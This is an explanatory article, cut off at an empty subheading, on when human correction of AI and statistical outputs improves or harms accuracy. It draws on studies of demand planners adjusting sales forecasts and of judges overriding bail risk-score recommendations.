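# Human correction of AI outputs: when it improves accuracy and when it adds noise or fatigue

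## What correcting an AI output means and when it can raise accuracy

Human correction of AI outputs means that a person checks what a model has produced, and changes it where it seems wrong, before anyone relies on it. Translation agencies have linguists review machine translations before clients see them, and hospitals have radiologists read scans on which software has already marked a suspected tumour. Organisations do this partly for accountability, since somebody has to answer for the result, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They also expect the reviewed version to be better than the model's original. Sometimes it is, but in many experiments it has been worse.

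A correction is any change a reviewer makes to an AI output, and its form depends on what the model produces. Reviewers edit text and drawn outlines, rewriting a sentence or shifting a boundary and leaving the rest alone. They adjust forecasts numerically, say from 400 units to 450. When the model recommends a decision, a reviewer who disagrees overrides it with their own decision. The form of the correction affects how researchers can score the result. An override is right or wrong, but an adjustment can be nearly right, and one round of edits can add an accurate sentence to a document and remove another.

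Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, call this arrangement AI assistance. They distinguish it from combination, where a formula merges the person's prediction with the model's, and from delegation, where a routing rule assigns each case to either the person or the model. Assistance is by far the most popular of the three.

Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* describes how the psychologist Paul Meehl collected twenty comparisons of clinical judgment with statistical prediction in 1954, on matters such as academic results and parole violations. Statistical prediction did as well or better in all but one. Meehl still saw a case for overriding a formula. He argued that if a formula gives someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, anyone who has just learned that the person is in hospital with a broken leg should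 ignore it. The broken leg is an example of private information, meaning something relevant that the reviewer knows and the model lacks.

### Better than what?

A study of correction can compare the corrected output with the raw AI output, with what people produce unaided, or with the better of the two, and this choice can change whether correction appears to help or hurt. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred photographs into sixteen categories. The freelancers gave an answer, then saw a model's suggestion and could switch to it. In the control group, 55.3% of first answers and 79.1% of final answers were right, while the model alone was right 85% of the time. The final answers were therefore nearly 24 points more accurate than unaided work but about six points less accurate than the model.

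The right comparison for corrected output depends on the decision being made. A firm that already runs a model and is deciding whether to pay reviewers needs to compare it with the model's raw output. A firm whose staff do everything by hand, and which wants to bring in a model under their supervision, needs to compare it with unaided human work, as does anyone whom the law forbids to automate fully. An organisation free to choose any arrangement needs to compare it with the better of the two, because it could always use the model or the human alone.

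Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result applies fairly directly to overrides. It is weaker evidence about edits, because only about a tenth of the results came from open-ended creation tasks. In those tasks, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

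Most of the pooled experiments used models that are now old, but one pattern in the results is more durable than the averages. The combination of person and AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same interface, and an AI of the same accuracy, on two tasks. Adding people lowered the AI's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews, which people do poorly, and raised it at identifying birds, which they do well.

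*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed online workers' answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again.

| Task and source | People alone | AI alone | Together | Together minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
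| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Bird images (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |
| Blurred photographs (Almog) | 55.3% | 85% | 79.1% | −5.9 points |
| Exam questions with Llama-3.1-8b (Kong and colleagues) | 61.2% (both groups) | 78.7% | 79.5% | +0.8 points |
| Exam questions with GPT-4o (Kong and colleagues) | 61.2% (both groups) | 88.4% | 85.1% | −3.3 points |

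Every row shows a gain over unaided work. Only the bird images show a clear gain over the raw output, since the gain with Llama could be due to chance. In two of these studies, people committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. That differs a little from correcting a draft, but the final step is much the same, because people still decide whether to keep or change an answer with the model's in view.

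### The arithmetic for right-or-wrong outputs

Suppose every output is either right or wrong. Call the share that is wrong before review the error prevalence, p. The reviewer turns some wrong outputs into right ones, and the share of wrong outputs repaired in this way is the fix rate, c. The reviewer also turns some right outputs into wrong ones, and the share of right outputs spoiled is the harm rate, h. Repairs add p·c to accuracy and damage takes away (1 − p)·h, so

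change in accuracy = p·c − (1 − p)·h

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, sets out this identity for language models that revise one another's answers. It also holds for human reviewers because it depends only on counts of items. It implies that review raises accuracy when c/h is greater than (1 − p)/p, the number of right outputs for every wrong one.

A reviewer who is careful by most standards can still lower accuracy when errors are rare. For example, a reviewer might repair half of all errors and spoil 3% of correct outputs. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 10% errors, the reviewer repairs 50 of the 100 wrong outputs and spoils 27 of the 900 correct ones, for a net gain of 23 correct outputs. In a batch of the same size with 2% errors, the reviewer repairs 10 and spoils about 29, for a net loss of about 19.

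| Error prevalence | Repaired per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 | Net change | Highest harm rate that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 24 | +76 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 50 | 27 | +23 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 25 | 28.5 | −3.5 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 10 | 29.4 | −19.4 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 5 | 29.7 | −24.7 | 0.5% |

Correction raises accuracy only when the share of outputs that are wrong, p, is above h/(c + h), which is about 5.7% here. In this formula, c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers fix, and h is the share of right outputs that they make wrong. Reitich points out that when 95% of outputs are already right, a harm rate above 1 in 19 lowers accuracy even if reviewers fix every error.

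The formula can be used to estimate minimum fix and harm rates from published accuracies. The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both the fake-review and bird tasks, so human correction raised accuracy only if the fix rate was more than 2.7 times the harm rate. In the bird task, accuracy rose by 17 points out of a possible 27, which means that people fixed at least 63% of the AI's errors. In the fake-review task, they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. In a study of lie detection, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who saw the predictions of a model that was about 90% accurate were 76% accurate themselves, which implies a harm rate of at least about 15%.

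These are only lower bounds, because before-and-after totals do not show how many items moved in each direction. In an example from Reitich, GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 arithmetic problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. It may have changed eight correct answers to wrong ones and fixed none, or changed 17 to wrong ones and fixed all nine that were wrong originally. A manager would want to know which, since a reviewer who misses errors needs a different remedy from one who changes correct answers.

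Reviewers can also notice an error without correcting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct outputs. If every disagreement had led to a change that fixed a planted error or made a correct output wrong, review would have raised accuracy only when more than about 19% of outputs were wrong. But the experts seldom acted on their doubts. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

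Kong and colleagues show in their model that a person who correctly weighs their own evidence and the AI's, allowing for how far the two overlap, is always at least as accurate as either alone. Reviewers who spoil more correct outputs than they fix wrong ones must therefore be weighing the evidence badly. The workers in their study gave the AI's answer only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that one reason is that people responsible for a decision feel a need to contribute to it, and accepting the machine's answer unchanged feels wrong. Almog's experiment gives this some support. When workers knew that an evaluator would see how often they switched to the AI's suggestion, they switched less, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

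### What changes as models improve

As AI errors become rarer, the fix and harm rates change in ways that partly offset each other. If the rates stayed constant, every reviewer who does any harm would eventually lower accuracy overall.

The fix rate probably falls as a model becomes more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of human review in high-loss settings, cites evidence that inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so reviewers are most likely to miss the errors left in a very accurate stream. Detection of rare targets also drops as a checking session goes on, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. The harm rate could fall as well if people learn to leave a good model's outputs alone, but it is doubtful that they learn fast enough. Kong and colleagues found that workers treated GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b almost identically, although the models' accuracy differed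 by nearly ten points. The workers roughly maintained accuracy with the weaker model but lost 3.3 points with the stronger one, as the formula predicts for reviewers whose habits do not change.

Accuracy is not always the right measure, though. The formula counts repairing an error and spoiling a correct output as equally important, and in many jobs they are not. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer in the example still breaks even if each repair does about three times as much good as each spoiled output does harm. Missing a tumour may well be more than three times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up scan. The formula also applies to whichever outputs the reviewer sees. Sending reviewers only the outputs with low confidence scores raises the error rate among the outputs they check, provided the scores are reasonably good at predicting errors.

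Checking also takes time, so it isn't worthwhile when errors are rare enough, even if the reviewer never makes a draft worse. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which an error, if there is one, takes five minutes to find on average. If repairing the error takes ten minutes and missing it leads to 600 minutes of work later, finding it saves 590 minutes. The first minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there, so checking is worthwhile only if the draft is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. But a worker has to check a model's drafts to learn its error rate, and Lijo calculates that establishing a rate below 0.85%, with 95% confidence, takes 352 checked drafts in a row without an error.

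### The condition for numerical outputs

Adjusting a numerical forecast makes its error larger or smaller, rather than simply turning a wrong answer right or a right one wrong. The usual measure is squared error, which penalises an error of 20 four times as heavily as an error of 10.

Let e be the amount by which the truth exceeds the model's forecast, and suppose that it averages zero over many cases. The reviewer moves each forecast by s + n. Here s is the informative part, and it is well calibrated: when s is 10, the truth does on average lie 10 above the forecast. The other part, n, is noise, which averages zero and has no connection with e or s. After the adjustment the miss is e − s − n. Squaring this and averaging over cases (written E) gives

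new squared error = E[e²] − 2·E[e·s] + E[s²] + E[n²]

since the terms that multiply n by something else average out to nothing. Calibration makes E[e·s] equal to E[s²], and so

change in squared error = variance of n − variance of s

The adjustment helps only when its informative part varies more than its noise. For example, a model might predict how many patients will come to a walk-in clinic each day with an average squared error of 400, or a typical miss of 20 patients. The receptionist knows about school closures and local events that shift the number by 10 up or down, a variance of 100. If the receptionist's guesses also vary randomly by 5 either way (variance 25), the adjustments cut the squared error to 325. If the receptionist knows just as much but the guesses vary randomly by 15 (variance 225), the squared error rises to 525.

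Noise in this sense is variation in judgments of the same case that has nothing to do with the case. Two teachers give the same essay different marks, or one teacher marks it higher before lunch than after. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) formally define it as the variation in a forecast that is uncorrelated with the outcome. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should answer 0.25, for an average squared error of 0.1875. One who learns the first toss answers 0 or 0.5, and the error drops to 0.125. Suppose the forecaster instead hears the results of two tosses and believes both count, when only one does. The answer is then always 0 or 1. These answers contain the same information as before, 0.0625 in variance terms, but also 0.125 of noise, and the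 average squared error rises to 0.25, which is higher than if the forecaster had heard nothing.

A consistent bias adds further error. If the receptionist also adds 8 patients to every forecast out of optimism, the squared error rises by another 64, the square of the bias. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting research, lists optimism among the usual causes of harmful adjustments, along with political interference and double counting, in which people adjust for something the model already accounts for.

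The noisy receptionist's adjustments still contain useful information, but they are too large. The condition assumes they are used in full. Shrinking each one to about 31% of its size (100 divided by 325, the informative share of the variance) would reduce the squared error to roughly 369, below the model's own 400.

People have trouble judging for themselves how much to correct an algorithm. In an experiment on predicting demand for 20 products, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports that participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using similar weights whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. They therefore corrected too little when they had such private information and too much when they didn't, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. A related study, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, attributes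 part of the problem to what organisations ask people for. Someone asked for a complete forecast has to reprocess data the algorithm has already used, and makes random errors in doing so. Asking only how much to adjust the forecast for private information avoids much of that noise, and the resulting predictions were more accurate.

### Anchoring, automation bias and agreement

Seeing the model's output first changes people's judgment through anchoring, the pull of an initial value or draft on the judgment that follows. For example, a used car's asking price influences a buyer even when the buyer knows the seller has inflated it. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) cites some evidence that forecasters who work from a statistical series start at its figure and adjust from there, though nobody had yet established how far this applies to economists who revise growth forecasts.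 Anchoring keeps reviewers with valuable private information from adjusting far enough, but it can help when a reviewer's adjustments are noisy. If it halved every adjustment made by the noisy receptionist, the squared error would fall to about 381 instead of rising to 525.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. In-Mind describes flight-simulator studies in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions. Automation bias differs from anchoring, in which a reviewer may study the case closely and still end up too close to the draft. It lowers both the fix rate and the harm rate in the formula. At the extreme, the reviewer accepts every output unchanged, so both rates are zero and the organisation is paying for a review that has no effect.

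Some studies have no reliable record of the right answer and instead report inter-rater agreement, the extent to which different people give the same answer on the same item. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since two people who weigh a suitcase on the same faulty scale will get the same wrong weight. Similarly, when reviewers all start from one model's draft, anchoring alone can bring their answers closer together, whether the model was right or wrong. A rise in agreement after an organisation introduces AI drafts is therefore weak evidence that accuracy has also risen.

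## Demand planners adjusting sales forecasts

Human corrections to sales forecasts are unusually easy to score. In most companies that make or sell goods, software first predicts demand for each product from its past sales, often with a simple method such as exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives the latest ones the most weight. Demand planners, the staff responsible for the forecasts, then review them, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production, and raise or lower the ones they disagree with. A few weeks later, the company can compare both sets of forecasts with actual sales to see which was closer.

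Companies measure the effect of planners' adjustments with forecast value added, the software's error minus the error after the adjustment. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give the example of a product for which the software forecasts 600 units, a planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The software missed by 20 and the planner by 70, so the value added is minus 50 units. To compare large and small products, companies usually divide each miss by actual sales. By this measure, the adjustment raised the error from 3.4% to 12.1%. Suppose the software forecasts 1,000 units of a second product, and the planner, who knows that a large customer has left, cuts this to 800. The company sells 780, so the adjustment lowers the error from 28.2% to 2.6%. The average error over the two products falls from 15.8% to 7.3%, so the planner has added 8.5 percentage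 points of value, even though the first adjustment made the forecast worse.

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, score an adjustment by dividing it by the change that would have matched sales exactly. One product needed a cut of 220 and got one of 200, a ratio of 0.91. Another needed a cut of 20 and got an increase of 50, a ratio of −2.5. An adjustment improves the forecast whenever the ratio is between 0 and 2. A planner who adjusts in the right direction therefore improves the forecast unless the change is at least twice the size needed, while a change in the wrong direction always makes the forecast worse.

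### Results from four companies

Fildes and Goodwin's report comes from a study of over 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. The researchers also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on their meetings. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

The report gives 75% as the share of forecasts that planners adjusted, but this seems to describe the three manufacturers. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, gives shares of 61% to 92% for the manufacturers and 8% and 14% for the retailer's two product groups. The overall share was 19% because the retailer supplied most of the data.

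On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies, according to Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. The retailer was the exception. At the manufacturers, adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points, but this modest gain combines a large benefit from lowering forecasts with considerable harm from raising them. The working paper gives the errors before and after adjustment:

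| Forecasts that planners changed | Average error, software | Average error, adjusted | Median error, software | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |

If the manufacturers' planners had made only their downward changes, the gain over the same set of forecasts would have been about 9 points instead of 3.6. The median error still fell when they raised forecasts, but a minority of very bad upward changes caused most of the loss in average accuracy.

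The retailer's figures look very poor partly because its planners were estimating the stock needed to cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than expected sales. Where the software forecast demand of 500 units, they might enter 550. They still called the result a forecast, and Fildes and Goodwin point out that other managers could easily have mistaken it for expected sales.

Percentage errors also make upward adjustments look worse than they are. Forecasting 100 and selling 50 counts as a 100% error, while forecasting 50 and selling 100 counts as only 50%. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, therefore compared the planners' average miss on each product with the software's. At one consumer-goods company, upward changes had left the average percentage error almost unchanged, at about 26%. On the new measure, they reduced the miss by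 about 12%, and downward changes reduced it by about 20%. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, likewise argue that many common error measures do not suit this kind of data.

The size of an adjustment also helps to predict whether it will improve the forecast. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward changes were in the right direction, against 55% of the smaller ones. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. However, when the 2006 working paper tested the effect of cancelling the smaller half of the manufacturers' adjustments, using data held back from the main analysis, the average error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% on forecasts they had raised and from 29.8% to 36.0% on those they had lowered. Many small downward changes were in the right direction but didn't go far enough. The main reason to avoid small adjustments is therefore the staff time they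 take, since each one can do only limited harm.

### Why small and upward changes often fail

Fildes and Goodwin suggest that making a large change takes some nerve, since senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Planners therefore tend to make large changes only when they have firm news of something important, and small ones when the news is doubtful or there is none.

People adjust forecasts without new information partly because they see patterns in random variation. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) describes an experiment in which business and doctoral students forecast artificial sales series whose level sometimes shifted. The students were slower than exponential smoothing to detect the shifts, and they also extrapolated from random ups and downs. Planners at the four companies could explain almost any movement in a sales graph. They could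 attribute a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price rise, and the lack of stocking up the year before to high interest rates. Feedback may not stop people from making such adjustments. The 2006 working paper cites an experiment in which people kept adjusting even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

Planners also want the forecast to be their own. *Judgmental adjustments*, a section of an OTexts forecasting textbook, notes that people who use statistical forecasts often have no training in how the software produces them, and that changing the numbers gives them a feeling of ownership. Fildes and Goodwin compare some of the smallest changes to leaving a calling card. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early and fewer of the later ones, when they feel they have done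 enough to justify the meeting. That is only an anecdote, but it suggests that something besides information prompts many of the changes.

Upward changes are also prone to optimism. When planners estimate the effect of a promotion, they listen to enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes were in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of downward ones. At the retailer, the figures were 51% and 21%. The researchers checked whether planners had expected a real increase but too early. If so, the next month's adjustment should usually have been right. But among the manufacturers' upward changes that followed a wrong-way adjustment, 43% were also in the wrong direction.

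Targets also push forecasts up. A company might aim for a 98.5% chance of getting through a period without running out of a product, which means holding more stock than it expects to sell. This target, called a service level, should affect how much the company orders but not its demand forecast. In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) report an experiment with 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants were more inclined to forecast too much during promotions when the service level was high. In earlier experiments, service levels influenced people's forecasts even when they had clear instructions to predict the most likely demand and a financial incentive to be accurate. This is a form of anchoring, but the anchor is a target instead of the software's output.

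### What planners know that the software does not

Planners also have good reasons to intervene, because a forecast based only on past sales cannot account for next month's promotion, a strike, a supply shortage or the loss of a customer. At three of the four companies, forecasters named promotions as the main reason for their adjustments. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) cites evidence that adjustments can improve forecasts for promotions, particularly when the statistical model leaves the promotions out. Fahimnia and colleagues add that the adjustments in the same research were often too large.

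Some older studies in Feddersen's review suggest that planners' knowledge is valuable. At five companies, managers' forecasts explained on average a quarter of the variation in outcomes that statistical models had left unexplained. In another study, practitioners' forecasts were significantly more accurate when they knew the particular products, but not when they knew only the industry. At a British healthcare company, managers were good at picking out the statistical forecasts that most needed revision.

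The software's forecasts were sometimes poor. At the retailer in the four-company study, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate on average than either the software or the planners. It is reasonable to distrust such a system, but the planners' upward changes made its forecasts worse.

People can also improve on newer systems, as participants did when they adjusted an AI system's recommended stock orders in the experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026). They departed from the recommendations most just after sudden jumps in demand. They also noticed lost orders that the system had missed, and for a blazer they ordered less in summer and more as autumn approached. The changes in demand contained information that the system had not fully used, whereas reacting to the latest sales figure causes errors when the change is random.

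*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in a common framework. This is the largest collection of field evidence, and its results are less encouraging. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products, though results varied between datasets. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large. There was only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues with little or no predictive value. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), a conference talk on the same data, gave a large error in the previous forecast as an example of what can prompt an adjustment.

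The share of products whose forecasts improve doesn't measure how much they improve, so planners may still know something useful. A few well-informed cuts to forecasts for products that nobody will buy could do more good than many small mistakes do harm. But the result suggests that planners often fail to separate what they know from what they have read into the sales graph. Their adjustments contain information, but also enough noise and bias to cancel much of its value.

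### Debiasing the adjusted forecasts

Planners' mistakes are partly predictable, so a formula can correct some of them. In the pooled analysis, a debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts. The 2010 procedure by Davydenko and colleagues, from the same research group, shows how such a correction can work, though the later version may differ in detail.

The analyst first puts products with different sales volumes on a common scale by dividing each product's past adjustments, and the errors left after them, by the average size of the software's forecast errors for that product. The analyst then fits a curve through the past cases from all products, showing the average error that followed an adjustment of a given size and direction. When a planner makes a new adjustment, the analyst reads the expected error off the curve, converts it back into units of the product, and corrects the planner's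 forecast by that amount.

For example, suppose the software's forecasts for a product are usually off by 50 units, and a planner raises one from 400 to 500. The adjustment is 100 units, or 2 on the common scale. If past increases of that size left forecasts too high by 1 on that scale, the expected excess is 50 units and the corrected forecast is 450. The formula halves the adjustment in this case, while a straight line fitted to the researchers' data would have roughly halved every adjustment.

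Davydenko and colleagues fitted the correction curve on about 80% of the data from a second consumer-goods company and tested it on the rest. The software's average percentage error was 26.0%, and the planners' adjustments reduced it only to 25.6%. Correcting those adjustments with the curve reduced it to 22.2%, using the better of two fitting methods. The planners evidently had useful information but made adjustments that were too large.

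Halving every adjustment is simple, but it can lose the benefit of good ones. In the 2006 working paper's test on the manufacturers' held-back data, halving reduced the average error on raised forecasts from 42.5% to 38.1% but increased it on lowered forecasts from 29.8% to 49.3%. A model that learned separate weights for upward and downward adjustments reduced the errors to 32.9% and 28.6%, respectively. The error on raised forecasts was then about the same as the software's before any adjustment, so upward adjustments at these companies added almost nothing to average accuracy even after correction.

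Fildes and colleagues also warn in the working paper that automatic correction could change how planners behave. Planners who know a formula will shrink their adjustments may put less effort into them or exaggerate them in advance. Their biases can also change, for instance after training, and the formula would then correct mistakes they no longer make.

### A field experiment with 1,888 products

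Most field studies of adjustment compare the software's original forecasts with the versions planners chose to change. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) instead report an experiment at a multinational maker of consumer goods, which was using machine learning to forecast demand from a large Chinese online retailer. They randomly assigned 1,888 products to three arrangements for 50 weeks. The software forecast 873 products alone. Planners could intervene at two of the six forecasting steps for another 746 products, and at all six for the remaining 269. The planners were 15 specialists, each with more than four years' experience.

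The researchers treated products launched within the previous six months as highly uncertain and older products as less uncertain. They measured the accuracy of forecasts made two weeks and 13 weeks ahead.

| Product and horizon | Software alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
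| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

The two-week figures are errors as a share of actual sales, so 0.50 means the forecast missed by 50%. The 13-week figures may be the same measure, but the paper's description could also fit a ratio of forecast to sales, in which case 1 would be perfect. Under either interpretation, full intervention gave the best 13-week forecasts for established products and the worst for new ones. For established products two weeks ahead, the lighter form of intervention gave the best forecasts, and full intervention did not differ significantly from no intervention.

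Human intervention was most harmful for new products, for which the software had less than six months of sales history. People can add value where the model lacks information, but only if they have information it doesn't. With a new product, planners have no more sales history than the software and no experience of how the product normally sells. With an established one, they can ask colleagues about changes in marketing or production over the next three months, and they have some basis for judging how those changes will affect sales. The software already had the schedule of promotions, so planners couldn't add much by pointing those out.

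The results therefore fit the idea if it refers to private information, but they don't prove it, because Revilla and colleagues did not measure what the planners knew about each product. Planners may also have done badly with new products because they overreacted to erratic early sales, which would be a problem of noise. But in a study in Feddersen's review, experienced warehouse planners did about as well as a statistical method on products with steady sales, and better on products with highly variable sales. Variable sales and a recent launch both create uncertainty, but a planner may know a great deal about an old product with variable sales.

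The experiment has limits. The results come from its final week, in April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting demand in many markets. Only about a quarter of the products were new, so full intervention on new products probably covered around 70 items. Intervening at all six steps also involved checking data and balancing the retailer's forecast against the supplier's, so the experiment tested more than final adjustments to a finished forecast.

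As companies put more of what planners know into their software, planners will have less private information to add. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a study in which forecasters using models that already accounted for promotions misread the information and adjusted too much. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) assigns the adjustment to a language model, which must support each change with evidence and stay within set constraints. Such a system still depends on someone recording the evidence, and a planner may hear about a lost customer by phone before anyone has recorded it.

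## Judges overriding bail recommendations

A court often never learns whether a judge was right to override an algorithm's advice, whereas a company learns how much of a product it sold whether or not a planner changed the forecast. In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until the case ends. The judge often sees a score for the risk of misconduct, which usually means missing a court date or being arrested again. A formula turns the score into a recommendation to release or detain, which the judge is free to override.

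*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines these overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city that has used risk scores since the mid-2000s. The data cover 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and probation status. It recommends detention only for defendants with the highest of six possible scores for new crime, about 16% of cases. Judges receive a short report with the scores, the recommendation and information that the algorithm does not use, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless, and any warnings from the court officer who prepared the report. They generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually takes less than five minutes.

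The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. They still paid attention to the algorithm, since their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changes from release to detain.

### Missing outcomes

When a judge releases someone against the algorithm's recommendation, the court learns whether that person returns to court and avoids rearrest. But it cannot learn what someone detained against the recommendation would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, they cannot simply count how many of the algorithm's errors judges corrected and how many of its correct recommendations judges overrode.

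Detained defendants may not have behaved like released ones with the same score. Judges may have detained them for reasons outside the score, such as a threat to a witness, in which case they were probably riskier. Considering only the extremes doesn't help much, because the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all the detained defendants would have behaved well or all would have committed misconduct.

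Judges also differ in how many people they want to release, and in this city their release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. Releasing more people usually means accepting riskier ones, so a lenient judge could look like a poor predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that any difference in misconduct comes from whom the judge released rather than how many. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the judge's choices with releasing the 80% who had the lowest scores.

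The researchers still needed to know how much misconduct there would have been under the algorithm. They could estimate this because judges work rotating shifts, which makes it close to chance which judge gets a case. The judges therefore see much the same mix of defendants but release different shares of them. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff on the risk score and take every defendant at or below it. For each judge, calculate the share of this group the judge released, and the share of those released who committed misconduct.
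2. Plot the judges on a graph using these two numbers, fit a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates the misconduct rate if the court released the whole group, as it would by following the algorithm at that cutoff.
3. Repeat this for other cutoffs and join up the estimates, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate.
4. Subtract the algorithm's rate from each judge's actual rate at the same release rate, and adjust for chance variation, which is large for judges with few cases.

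For example, the algorithm recommended release for 84.5% of defendants, and the line for this group reaches a misconduct rate of 13.8% if all of them are released. If a judge also released 84.5% of all defendants, and 16% of those released committed misconduct, the judge would be 2.2 points worse than the algorithm.

The method assumes that judges are assigned cases more or less at random, that the line still holds where it extends beyond most of the data, and that judges are trying to prevent misconduct. Many similar methods also assume, in effect, that judges are equally skilled, but this one doesn't. The assumption about the line seems fairly safe, because the line doesn't have to extend far when some judges already release nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and allowed for the best and worst outcomes among the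 remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### A poor average with some good judges

In the main analysis, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although this figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. These results are based on all of each judge's decisions together, so they do not mean that 90% of overrides were wrong.

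The estimates suggest that the people judges detained were less risky than those they released. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants and would have been an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. That gap is only slightly larger than the estimate's standard error, so it is weak evidence. Even if releasing everyone had lowered the rate among released defendants, it would have raised the number who committed misconduct from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants.

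The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report that these judges were also fairer, as measured by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

The average of 2.4 points is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular judge's overrides. When the researchers divided the judges into two groups, overrides raised misconduct by 3.5 points in the weaker group and lowered it by 1.5 points in the stronger one. The stronger group is broader than the top 10%, since it includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Someone who saw only the average might ban all overrides, but allowing only the stronger group to override would prevent the weaker group's harm while keeping the stronger group's benefit.

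Luck probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers used the same outcomes to form the groups and to compare them. But much of the difference in skill lasted. Among 54 judges with enough cases, if one judge's early record predicted a misconduct rate 1 point further above the algorithm's than another judge's did, the first judge's rate in later cases was, on average, 0.69 points further above it. A court would still struggle to tell which judges should override, because estimates of individual judges' skill are generally too imprecise to be reliable.

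### What the better judges did differently

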